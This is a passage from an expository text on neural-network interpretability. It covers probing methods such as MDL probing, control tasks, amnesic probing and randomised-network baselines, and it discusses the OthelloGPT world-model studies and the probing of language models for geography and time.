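Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure of ease. Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only one has the tags and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. They start with a small batch, sent without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A tag to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. The total is

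> code length = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(tag | activation)

where t₁ is the size of the first batch, K is the number of possible tags, and the sum runs over all later tags.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 words and four possible tags. The tags for the first 100 words take 2 bits each to encode, or 200 bits. If the probe then gives the correct tag a probability of 0.5 for each of the next 400 words, those take 400 bits, and if it gives 0.9 for each of the last 500, those take 76. The total is 676 bits. On a task with less structure, the probe might give the correct tag a probability of only 0.3 for the middle 400 words and 0.9 for the last 500, which brings the total to 971 bits. Both probes reach 0.9, but the second needs more examples to do so.

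Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison using a large neural network as the probe. Layer 0 is ELMo's table of word vectors, which do not depend on the surrounding words.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
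| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Without compression, the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because the random tags depend only on the word and the real ones depend partly on context. Code length still clearly separates the two tasks, as it did with all ten probe sizes that Voita and Titov tried. Accuracy was higher on the random task for eight of the ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by code length didn't.

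In a version of the measure that directly includes the complexity of the probe's weights, training removes units the probe doesn't need. Each hidden layer of the probe started with 1,000 units and kept between 33 and 75 for the real tags, compared with between 137 and 481 for the random ones.

Code length is the better measure of how easily a probe can read a property, and it removes much of the guesswork in choosing a probe. It doesn't settle the argument about ELMo's layers, because layer 1 has the shorter code for real tags but layer 2 has the larger gap in code length between real and random tags. Which layer is better depends on whether one wants parts of speech to be easy to read, or easier to read than the word's identity. The result also depends on the family of probes and the amount of data, and what is easy for a probe to read may differ from what is easy for ELMo's later computation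 to use.

### Is the information used?

All of these measures concern what a probe can read. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a network also encodes properties that its task doesn't require. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One training set contained only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the network decide. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on equally large samples of ordinary pairs. They then probed both groups of networks for tense, using sentences in which it varied.

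In one type of network, the probe identified tense with 82.9 per cent accuracy after ordinary training and 82.8 per cent after training on past-tense pairs. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Across all the networks, and in similar tests for singular and plural subjects and objects, removing the variation from the training data lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the same type of network started from random vectors and trained on the full data, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Even with random vectors, varying the tense in the training data made little difference. Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task in which the network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings, and a probe could still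 detect it well above chance.

So a network can carry information that doesn't help with its training task. The networks tested were small and older in design than BERT, and the test is hard to transfer to a language model. Because a language model is trained to predict words of every kind, almost any property of a text is relevant to its task. Whether the model uses a given property is still an open question.

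Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, addressed this by removing a property from BERT's activations and checking whether its word predictions got worse. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Deleting that many directions could make predictions worse regardless of what information they held, so as a control they measured the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

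BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly before any removal. The figure is high because the input included the word to be predicted.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
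| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing parts of speech harms BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions does. A probe can read phrase boundaries with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, but removing them does no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers. But when they hid the word to be predicted, as in most of BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 point, so BERT may use them slightly even at the last layer.

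The result for grammatical dependencies is much weaker. Deleting 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves almost nothing to predict from. With the word hidden, removing the property and removing random directions gave the same accuracy, 4.67 per cent. Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance, but with six properties, a correlation would have had to be nearly perfect to reach statistical significance.

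### What else the removal destroys

A bigger problem is that a probe rarely isolates one property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use correlated features even when the right feature alone would give perfect accuracy. The common training methods they analysed tend towards the dividing line that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, and using a correlated feature can widen that gap.

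Suppose the shop's chatbot has activations of two numbers. The first shows how strongly a message reads as a complaint, and the second how formal it is. The chatbot apologises if the first is above zero and ignores the second. A perfect probe for formality would have weights (0, 1). But complaints tend to be more formal, and training produces (1, 2). Now take a mild, formal complaint with activation (0.5, 2). Deleting the probe's direction means subtracting 0.9 times the weights:

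> (0.5, 2) − 0.9 × (1, 2) = (−0.4, 0.2)

The first number is now negative, and the chatbot stops apologising. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had been using formality.

In experiments on four datasets, removing a property destroyed more of the main task's information the more the two were correlated, until the classifier was guessing. Deleting random directions doesn't guard against this, because random directions rarely line up with the correlated feature. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. This restored word prediction to 92.7 per cent for the 45 parts of speech but only 73.8 per cent for dependencies, so removing dependencies had destroyed other information too. Even full recovery wouldn't prove that only the intended property had been removed, since the returned labels also carry information about whatever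 correlates with them.

So if a model performs just as well after a property is removed, it probably didn't need the property at that point, at least in any form that a linear probe can find. But losing the property is only one possible reason for worse performance. Ravichander and colleagues had made the same argument about a related method.

### What shuffled labels can't exclude

Control tasks are still standard. Barez and colleagues describe them as assigning random labels to inputs, but that description covers two different procedures. Hewitt and Liang give each word a fixed random tag, so a probe can learn the tags and apply them to the same words in new sentences. Many researchers instead shuffle the labels among individual examples. A probe can't learn anything from shuffled labels that helps it on new examples, so its test accuracy should fall to chance however powerful it is.

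Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control in *Knowing Before Answering*. They gave 16 language models questions with five documents each and trained probes to tell whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question, insufficient or contradictory. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across the models. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy averaged 0.332, close to the 0.333 expected from guessing. They take the difference as evidence that the probe relies on meaningful labels instead of separating arbitrary classes.

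The control rules out overfitting and leaks between the training and test data. It can't rule out a surface cue, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to any cue. If the shop's complaint probe only detected the word "refund", it would still fall to chance with shuffled labels.

The probes could be recognising contradictory sets by their repetition. Huq and colleagues made each contradictory set by taking the document with the answer and adding a copy with a different answer, and no other sets were built with two near-identical documents. A classifier based on word frequencies scored only 0.356, but it isn't designed to detect that two of five documents match. Huq and colleagues also translated 60 sets into another language and back, and accuracy stayed at 0.80 to 0.83. But translation changes the wording of both copies in much the same way, so they probably still resembled each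 other. Nobody has shown that the probes use this cue. Adding sets with two near-copies that agree would test whether they do.

Such a cue can be strong. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) used probes to test whether the activations of models that answer questions about video indicate that the necessary evidence has appeared. Elapsed time alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.950 when all the "not yet" clips came from before the evidence, but with an AUROC of only 0.527 when they came from both before and after it. With shuffled labels, the AUROC would be about 0.5 in either case. On the balanced clips, the probes still reached 0.733 to 0.905 across seven models.

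Ben-Ami and colleagues also used a much stronger control, in which they showed a model identical frames with two different questions, only one of which could be answered from the frames. A probe that relied only on properties of the frames, such as elapsed time or brightness, must score exactly 0.5 on this test, and their probe scored 0.727.

If a researcher can't hold the suspected cue constant, they can shuffle labels only among examples that share it. The shop could shuffle complaint labels among messages that contain "refund", and separately among those that don't. A probe trained on these labels can still use the word, so the real probe has to find something more to beat it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this control with activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predicted which activations would lead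 to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, and shuffling labels only among activations from the same position preserved that pattern. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

This works only for cues the researcher has thought of. Braun, who probed models for signs that they had seen test questions during training, added a broader control. Besides random labels, Braun used the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the suspect questions and a comparison set. Its features include the layer 0 numbers, short sequences of letters, length, punctuation, and how well an unrelated language model predicts each question. The natural next step is to subtract this classifier's accuracy from the probe's.

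Braun found that the subtraction can produce many false positives. In simulations with no contamination, the false positive rate was 3 per cent when the surface classifier had 96 features and 99 per cent when it had 1,200. With limited data, the extra features lowered the classifier's accuracy from 65 to 57 per cent, so the probe appeared to detect information that was absent from the surface features.

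Braun therefore compared how probe accuracy changed from layer to layer, which cancels out the surface classifier's score. Braun then subtracted the same pattern for two sets of questions that differed on the surface but were both believed to be absent from the training data. This correction kept false positives near 5 per cent in simulations, but on real models it was noisy, varying 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the test result would by chance. The one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun included that noise. Braun reported no contamination, even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions.

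## The board inside a network trained on Othello moves

A probe can also miss a property that a network encodes and uses. The best-known case comes from Othello, a game in which two players, black and white, take turns placing discs of their colour on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and black moves first. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. A move can change discs far from the new one, so working out the colours on the board from a list of moves takes some calculation.

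### Training on moves alone

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT, the same kind of network as most large language models, to predict the next move in an Othello game. It received no information about the rules or the board. It had 8 layers, activations of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing.

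The network trained on synthetic games made an illegal top prediction only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. To check whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

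They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. The nonlinear probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of about 53 per cent, because 53 per cent of squares hold a disc on average. Recognising empty squares is easy, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A probe that recognises every empty square but guesses the colour of each disc gets half the discs wrong, or about 26.5 per cent of all squares. The linear probe had almost exactly this error rate on the untrained network. So the linear probes had learned little about colour, even from the trained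 networks.

The nonlinear probe did far better, but a flexible probe can learn to compute a property by itself, as the part-of-speech experiments showed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for the Othello result. The same probe had an error rate of 25.4 per cent on the untrained network, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The trained network might supply partial calculations that a flexible probe could complete.

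Intervening on the network's activations gives a better answer. Li and colleagues chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe read the disc as black. If the network uses this information, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. For a board with eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves they missed. Seven correct predictions out of eight would therefore count as two errors.

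Over 1,000 positions, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, both scored against the altered board. For another 1,000 positions that can't arise in legal play, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This is much stronger evidence of use than the deletion experiments on BERT, because many kinds of damage can make predictions worse, but this edit had to produce a particular new set of moves.

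### Why the linear probes failed

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These labels swap every turn, even when the disc doesn't change.

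In a game that opens F5, F6, D3, C5, the disc on D4 starts out white. Black's second move, D3, traps it against the black disc on D5 and turns it black. Suppose the activation has just two numbers. The first is 1 if the D4 disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs". The second is 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does.

| After | D4 | Next to move | Relative label | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
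| Black plays F5 | white | white | mine | (1, −1) |
| White plays F6 | white | black | theirs | (−1, 1) |
| Black plays D3 | black | white | theirs | (−1, −1) |
| White plays C5 | black | black | mine | (1, 1) |

A linear probe for "black" has weights a and b and a threshold c. The two black cases score −a − b and a + b, which sum to zero, so both can be above c only if c is negative. The two white cases score a − b and b − a, which also sum to zero, so neither is above c only if c is zero or more. Since c can't meet both conditions, no choice of weights and threshold gets all four cases right.

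A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply the two numbers, which gives 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe for "mine" needs only the first number. A linear probe for "black" would also work if the researcher trained it only on positions where black moves next, because "mine" then always means black.

Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the new labels, using the same network that had learned from synthetic games. The probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.0 per cent for a linear probe for black and white and 98.7 per cent for a nonlinear one. They also used the linear directions to intervene on the network. To change a disc from "theirs" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This lowered the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the older method did. Adding the "empty" direction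 to erase a disc lowered it from 2.73 to 0.02.

They also found that some attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves. This suggests that the network itself uses relative labels, and that they are not just convenient for the probe.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared these probes with a stricter baseline than an untrained network. This baseline predicts each square from who played there and how long ago, but never calculates which discs change colour. It still reaches 80 per cent accuracy for black, white and empty. Garg then asks how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

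> share of the gap closed = (probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white was 89 per cent accurate, closing 45 per cent of the gap (0.09 / 0.20). The linear probe was 74 per cent accurate, which was worse than the baseline. With the relative labels, the baseline was 81 per cent, and a linear probe reached 99 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap. Garg points out that a baseline that roughly estimated which discs change colour would be higher still, but 99 per cent leaves little doubt that the activations contain the results of those changes. The nonlinear probe probably did worse than in the earlier papers because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, and even a flexible probe may need a lot of data when the labels don't match the network's representation.

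### What a failed probe rules out

The linear probes correctly showed that black and white can't be linearly decoded from this network with any accuracy. It was a mistake to conclude from this that the network had no linear representation of the board. Larger samples lower a study's detection limit, but they wouldn't have helped here, because the network encodes a piece's color only in combination with whose turn it is, and no linear probe can decode color from that.

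A null result therefore applies only to the labelling that was tested. Suppose the activations of the shop's chatbot encode whether the angry person is the current speaker or the other party. A linear probe for "the customer is angry" would then succeed on customer messages or staff messages alone, but fail on a mixture of the two. Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions" when choosing what to look for. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network can reuse more of its calculations if it works with "mine" and "theirs", even though black and white seem natural to someone looking at a board.

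A linear probe tests for only one form of encoding. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. Whether that counts as a linear representation depends on whether one considers distance or squared distance the natural quantity. Trying a flexible probe alongside a linear one can help. The flexible probe's error rate was about 19 points lower than the linear probe's on the Othello network trained on synthetic games, but only about 1 point lower on an untrained network. Such a gap is a good reason to look for another labelling before giving up on a linear representation, though each new labelling is another test to correct for.

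Probe results also depend on the layer and position. Li and colleagues found that their nonlinear probes were most accurate on discs whose colour had stayed the same for some time, but not too long. Testing only on recently changed discs would have shown lower accuracy.

Interventions can produce false negatives for similar reasons. In one example from Li and colleagues, an edit at the fifth layer changed a disc's colour, and the next layer changed it back. Later layers can still use the old information in unedited activations, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit at each later layer. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers to get a reliable effect. Someone who had edited only one layer might have concluded that the network didn't use the board.

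### A board computed by many local rules

The probes and edits together are good evidence that the network has an internal board and uses it. But people who say a network has a "world model" often mean more. They may mean that it has learned the rules in a compact, general form, that it treats a position the same way however the players reached it, or that it can use the board for new purposes.

Nanda and colleagues found the first complication themselves when they compared the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer from which the network's provisional predictions were all legal. If the network always worked out the board before the moves, the probes would read the full board at the earlier layer. From about move 30, the predictions were often all legal at an earlier layer than that, and this happened more often as the game went on, possibly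 because few squares are empty late in the game and most of them may be legal moves, so a shortcut can work. Editing the network's internal board after move 30 still changed the predictions, lowering the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably uses the board alongside shortcuts.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, looked at how the network computes the board. It describes a rule in the first two layers that is roughly "if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, make B4, C4 and D4 more likely to be 'theirs'". The rule is sometimes wrong, for example when B4 is "mine", and later layers then correct it. The researchers also saw the network's estimates for individual squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as expected if it adds up many rules that are usually but not always right.

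The network also seems to use local patterns to predict legal moves. A move is legal if a line of the opponent's discs runs from that square to one of the player's own, and there are 1,036 such patterns on the board. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detected a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Neurons in just three layers covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns. Switching off a pattern neuron in one of the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 per cent on average. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by an average of 15 per cent, so the neurons there seem to make legal moves less likely.

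The researchers' best guess was that the network has learned only a collection of independent rules, though they could not exclude a compact algorithm as well. Several commenters on the report doubted that the network could do much else. Replaying the game move by move, the obvious way to work out the board, takes up to 60 steps, and the network has 8 layers. The network also processes all the moves in parallel, so it can't use the finished board from move 20 to compute the board at move 21. Even an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if it ran in parallel. This is a good argument against treating local rules as proof that there is no board. It doesn't show that the network has learned Othello's rules in a general form, and a collection of local rules may well fail in rare board positions.

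### Testing whether the board is coherent

Checking that predicted moves are legal is a weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks a column at random would still make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

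Vafa and colleagues proposed two tests that check moves further ahead. In the *compression* test, two different openings lead to the same board, so the same continuations should be legal after both. They sampled up to 30 continuations that the network accepted after the first opening, meaning that it gave every move a probability above 1 per cent. The network failed for that pair of openings if it rejected any of these continuations after the second. In the *distinction* test, the openings lead to different boards, and the network should accept some continuations for only one of them. Precision is the share of the differences the network finds that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that it finds.

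They applied the tests to Li and colleagues' two networks. They also had the networks play whole games in which each predicted move had some chance of being replaced by a random legal one. The last column shows the share of games that stayed legal when that chance was 10 per cent.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
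| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | not reported |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The synthetic network, which Nanda and colleagues studied, passes easily. The championship network fails, although a nonlinear probe could read the board from it with about 90 per cent accuracy. The compression test may be too harsh on this network. Expert players avoid bad moves, so a network that predicts expert play can give a legal move a probability below 1 per cent, which the test counts as a rejection. The detour result is harder to dismiss. All the championship network's games were legal without detours, but a third were illegal when each move had a 1 per cent chance of being random.

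Vafa and colleagues similarly found, in networks trained on taxi directions in Manhattan, that a probe can read a state accurately even when the network handles that state inconsistently. A linear probe could read the current intersection with 91 per cent accuracy in a network trained on shortest routes. But that network's compression score was 0.10, and random detours at 1 per cent of turns reduced its share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent. A map reconstructed from the routes of another network, trained on random walks, contained streets that could not exist.

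### Carrying the board over to a new task

A network that has learned how Othello works should learn other things about Othello boards more easily. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving every board a random label of 0 or 1 and training networks further on a small number of labelled games, then repeating the process with many sets of random labels. If a network relies on the board when it generalises, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and its answers for different boards should not consistently match.

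The table gives both scores for five kinds of network. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. "Pretrained" networks had first learned to predict Othello moves, while "untrained" ones started the new task from random weights. The transformer is the design used in GPT. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that read a sequence one step at a time, and the two Mamba networks are more recent alternatives.

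| Network | Same board, untrained | Same board, pretrained | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on Othello moves made four of the five networks treat identical boards more consistently, but didn't help the transformer. It made all five worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. They found that the networks were significantly more likely to confuse two boards if the legal moves matched. When they trained Mamba networks to output the whole board, the networks' boards often contained mistakes but still had the correct set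 of legal moves.

This is the most serious challenge to the claim of a general world model, but it has some weaknesses. With random labels, the labels of two boards that differ by one disc are as unrelated as those of any other two. A network with a good internal board might still treat the two boards alike, because their activations would be similar, and that would count against it. Vafa and colleagues also tried more natural tasks, such as predicting whether black or white has more discs, and networks that scored better on the main test did better on these. But these tasks use absolute colours, so a network that encodes discs as "mine" and "theirs" must first combine the board with whose turn it is. The first linear probes failed for the same reason, although further training can overcome this obstacle.

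It's also unclear how far the results apply to Li and colleagues' network. Vafa and colleagues trained their own, and they give the share of its top predictions that were legal moves as about 90 per cent in one place and nearly 100 per cent in another. The share was 99.99 per cent for the original network trained on synthetic games.

### The defenders' reply

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the Othello findings a "compelling affirmative example" of an internal model of something outside the network. The interventions are still the best argument for this view, particularly those on boards that legal play can't produce. If the network had only memorised which moves tend to follow which, we would not expect it to respond correctly to such boards.

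*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work that also found the linear board in other transformers, even those with a single layer and a single attention head, with a stronger representation in deeper ones. The paper treats the board and the local rules as compatible. In its account, the network first updates the board and then computes the legal moves from it, and neurons that apply simple rules are part of this process.

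*MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on several variants of the game, some with changed rules and one with scrambled names for the squares. Some networks learned one variant and others learned a mixture. Linear probes could read "mine", "theirs" and empty for every variant, though less accurately in the mixed networks and at earlier layers. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network or one set of rules. Other researchers now start from the linear board. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which studies how the original network responds to rule violations, takes its readings after layer 5 because accuracy is high there.

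These replications support the claim that networks trained on legal play develop a readable representation of the board. They don't answer the 2025 objection, which concerns how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. A network could represent the board accurately, use that representation to predict moves, and still rely on something cruder when it learns a new task.

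## Sentiment and geography tested against randomised networks

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) describe putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what each person was feeling. The scanner records a signal, related to blood oxygen in a living brain, from small cubes called voxels. The researchers tested whether the signal in each of 8,064 voxels changed when a photograph was on display. Sixteen voxels passed a test with an error rate of one in 1,000, and some of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

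The error was to judge each of 8,064 tests as if it were the only one. At that error rate, about eight voxels should pass by chance. The researchers had also ignored groups of fewer than three voxels, but this gives little protection because false positives tend to cluster in neighbouring voxels, as they do in neighbouring layers. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a much more lenient threshold. In a longer article about the scan, Bennett and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the relevant brain-imaging articles in *NeuroImage* in 2008 made such a correction, but only 9 of 42 presenters at one conference session did.

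A researcher who probes every layer of a network and reports the best one makes the same mistake. But correcting for the number of tests isn't enough for probes. The salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, but even a network with random weights holds information about its input because it turns different sentences into different activations. A probe can learn to read that information, and a larger sample only makes the result more convincing.

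### Counting the random networks that do as well

The Othello researchers compared their trained network with an untrained one, but a single comparison doesn't show how much untrained networks vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test. The researcher makes B copies of the network with new random weights, then trains and scores a probe on each copy in exactly the same way as on the trained network. The copies serve as null models. The p-value is

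> p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The formula adds 1 to count the trained network along with its B randomised copies. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among these B + 1 networks. With 20 copies, it would come first one time in 21.

Suppose the complaint probe is 90 per cent accurate on the shop's chatbot, and between 79 and 88 per cent accurate on 20 random copies. No copy does as well, so p = 1/21, or 0.048, which just passes a 5 per cent test. If one copy had reached 90 per cent, p would be 2/21, or 0.095, and the result would fail. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. Up to four copies could then match the trained network and the result would still pass, since 5/101 is 0.0495.

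The test controls false positives for any number of copies, but using few copies makes it easier to miss a real difference. Testing several layers separately also requires more copies. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers lowers the significance threshold to 0.0042, which no result can meet with fewer than 239 copies. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each copy needs fewer copies.

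The p-value doesn't measure how large the difference is, so researchers should also report an effect size. If the random copies average 84 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points, a score of 90 per cent is 3 standard deviations above their average.

### Sentiment and parts of speech in BERT

Méloux and colleagues first tried the test on a standard task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They averaged BERT's activations over the words of each text and trained a linear probe at each layer, using 1,000 sentences. They then repeated this with 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

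The probes on the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But the test could not distinguish the trained network from the 100 random copies at any layer. At the usual 5 per cent level, this means at least five of the copies did as well at each layer.

Random networks probably perform this well because they still give each word its own fixed vector. Averaging these vectors over a review therefore preserves a rough record of its words, and the probe can learn that "dreadful" indicates a negative review. In that case, the probe learns about sentiment from its training labels, and the network only needs to represent different words differently.

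BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew towards the later layers, and 1,000 sentences may be too few to establish a modest difference. A better test would use misleadingly worded sentences, such as "not nearly as dreadful as I'd feared".

For parts of speech, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on individual words from 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers scored significantly better than the random copies. The effect sizes were also much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common tag. They warn against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the word alone and is still present after random layers.

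### A map of the world

The third experiment re-examined a well-known claim from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 language models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of its name. They also trained probes to predict the locations of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

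They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation that a set of predictions accounts for:

> R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose three cities have latitudes of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and a probe predicts 10, 30 and 50. The squared errors add up to 200 and the squared distances from the average add up to 1,800, so R² is 1 − 200/1,800, or about 0.89. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0, and perfect predictions give 1.

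For places worldwide, R² was 0.88 in the model with 7 billion weights and 0.91 in the one with 70 billion. Nonlinear probes did little better. Asking the model for a place's location before giving its name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R². Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on the list of world places with Pythia-160m, a far smaller model. They made 100 copies that kept its trained word vectors but had all the later layers randomised. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after they passed through the randomised layers. The trained model did slightly better than the random copies in most layers, and in its last layers it was about 25 standard deviations above them. Méloux and colleagues take this as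 confirmation that the model learns to encode space beyond what its word vectors contain.

To show that the trained blocks add geographical information, their score must be higher than the word vectors' score as well as the random copies'. Random blocks make the information harder to read, so a network whose blocks did nothing would still have the word vectors' R² of 0.45 at the last layer and beat the random copies' 0.38.

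Larger models pass this stricter test. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reproduced Gurnee and Tegmark's result for the 7-billion-weight model. Averaging the model's own starting vectors over the tokens of each name gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. At a later layer, both R² values were 0.88.

### How much geography is in the words?

Probes on a trained network can outperform probes on a random one and still do no better than a simple program that uses only the names. Garg built such a baseline for Gurnee and Tegmark's data, based only on the spelling of each name, as counts of two- to four-character sequences. The last column shows how far the probes on the largest model closed the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

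| Dataset | R², spelling only | R², Llama-2, 7 billion | R², Llama-2, 70 billion | Share of gap closed, 70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 86% |
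| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 54% |

Spelling accounts for a surprising amount of the probes' scores, but they do much better than the spelling baseline for places worldwide and in the United States. For New York City, the largest model's score is within the margin of error of the baseline, and the smaller model's is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark had noted that the largest model's advantage over the others was greatest there, and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities. But names in the New York data often contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may just make better use of these.

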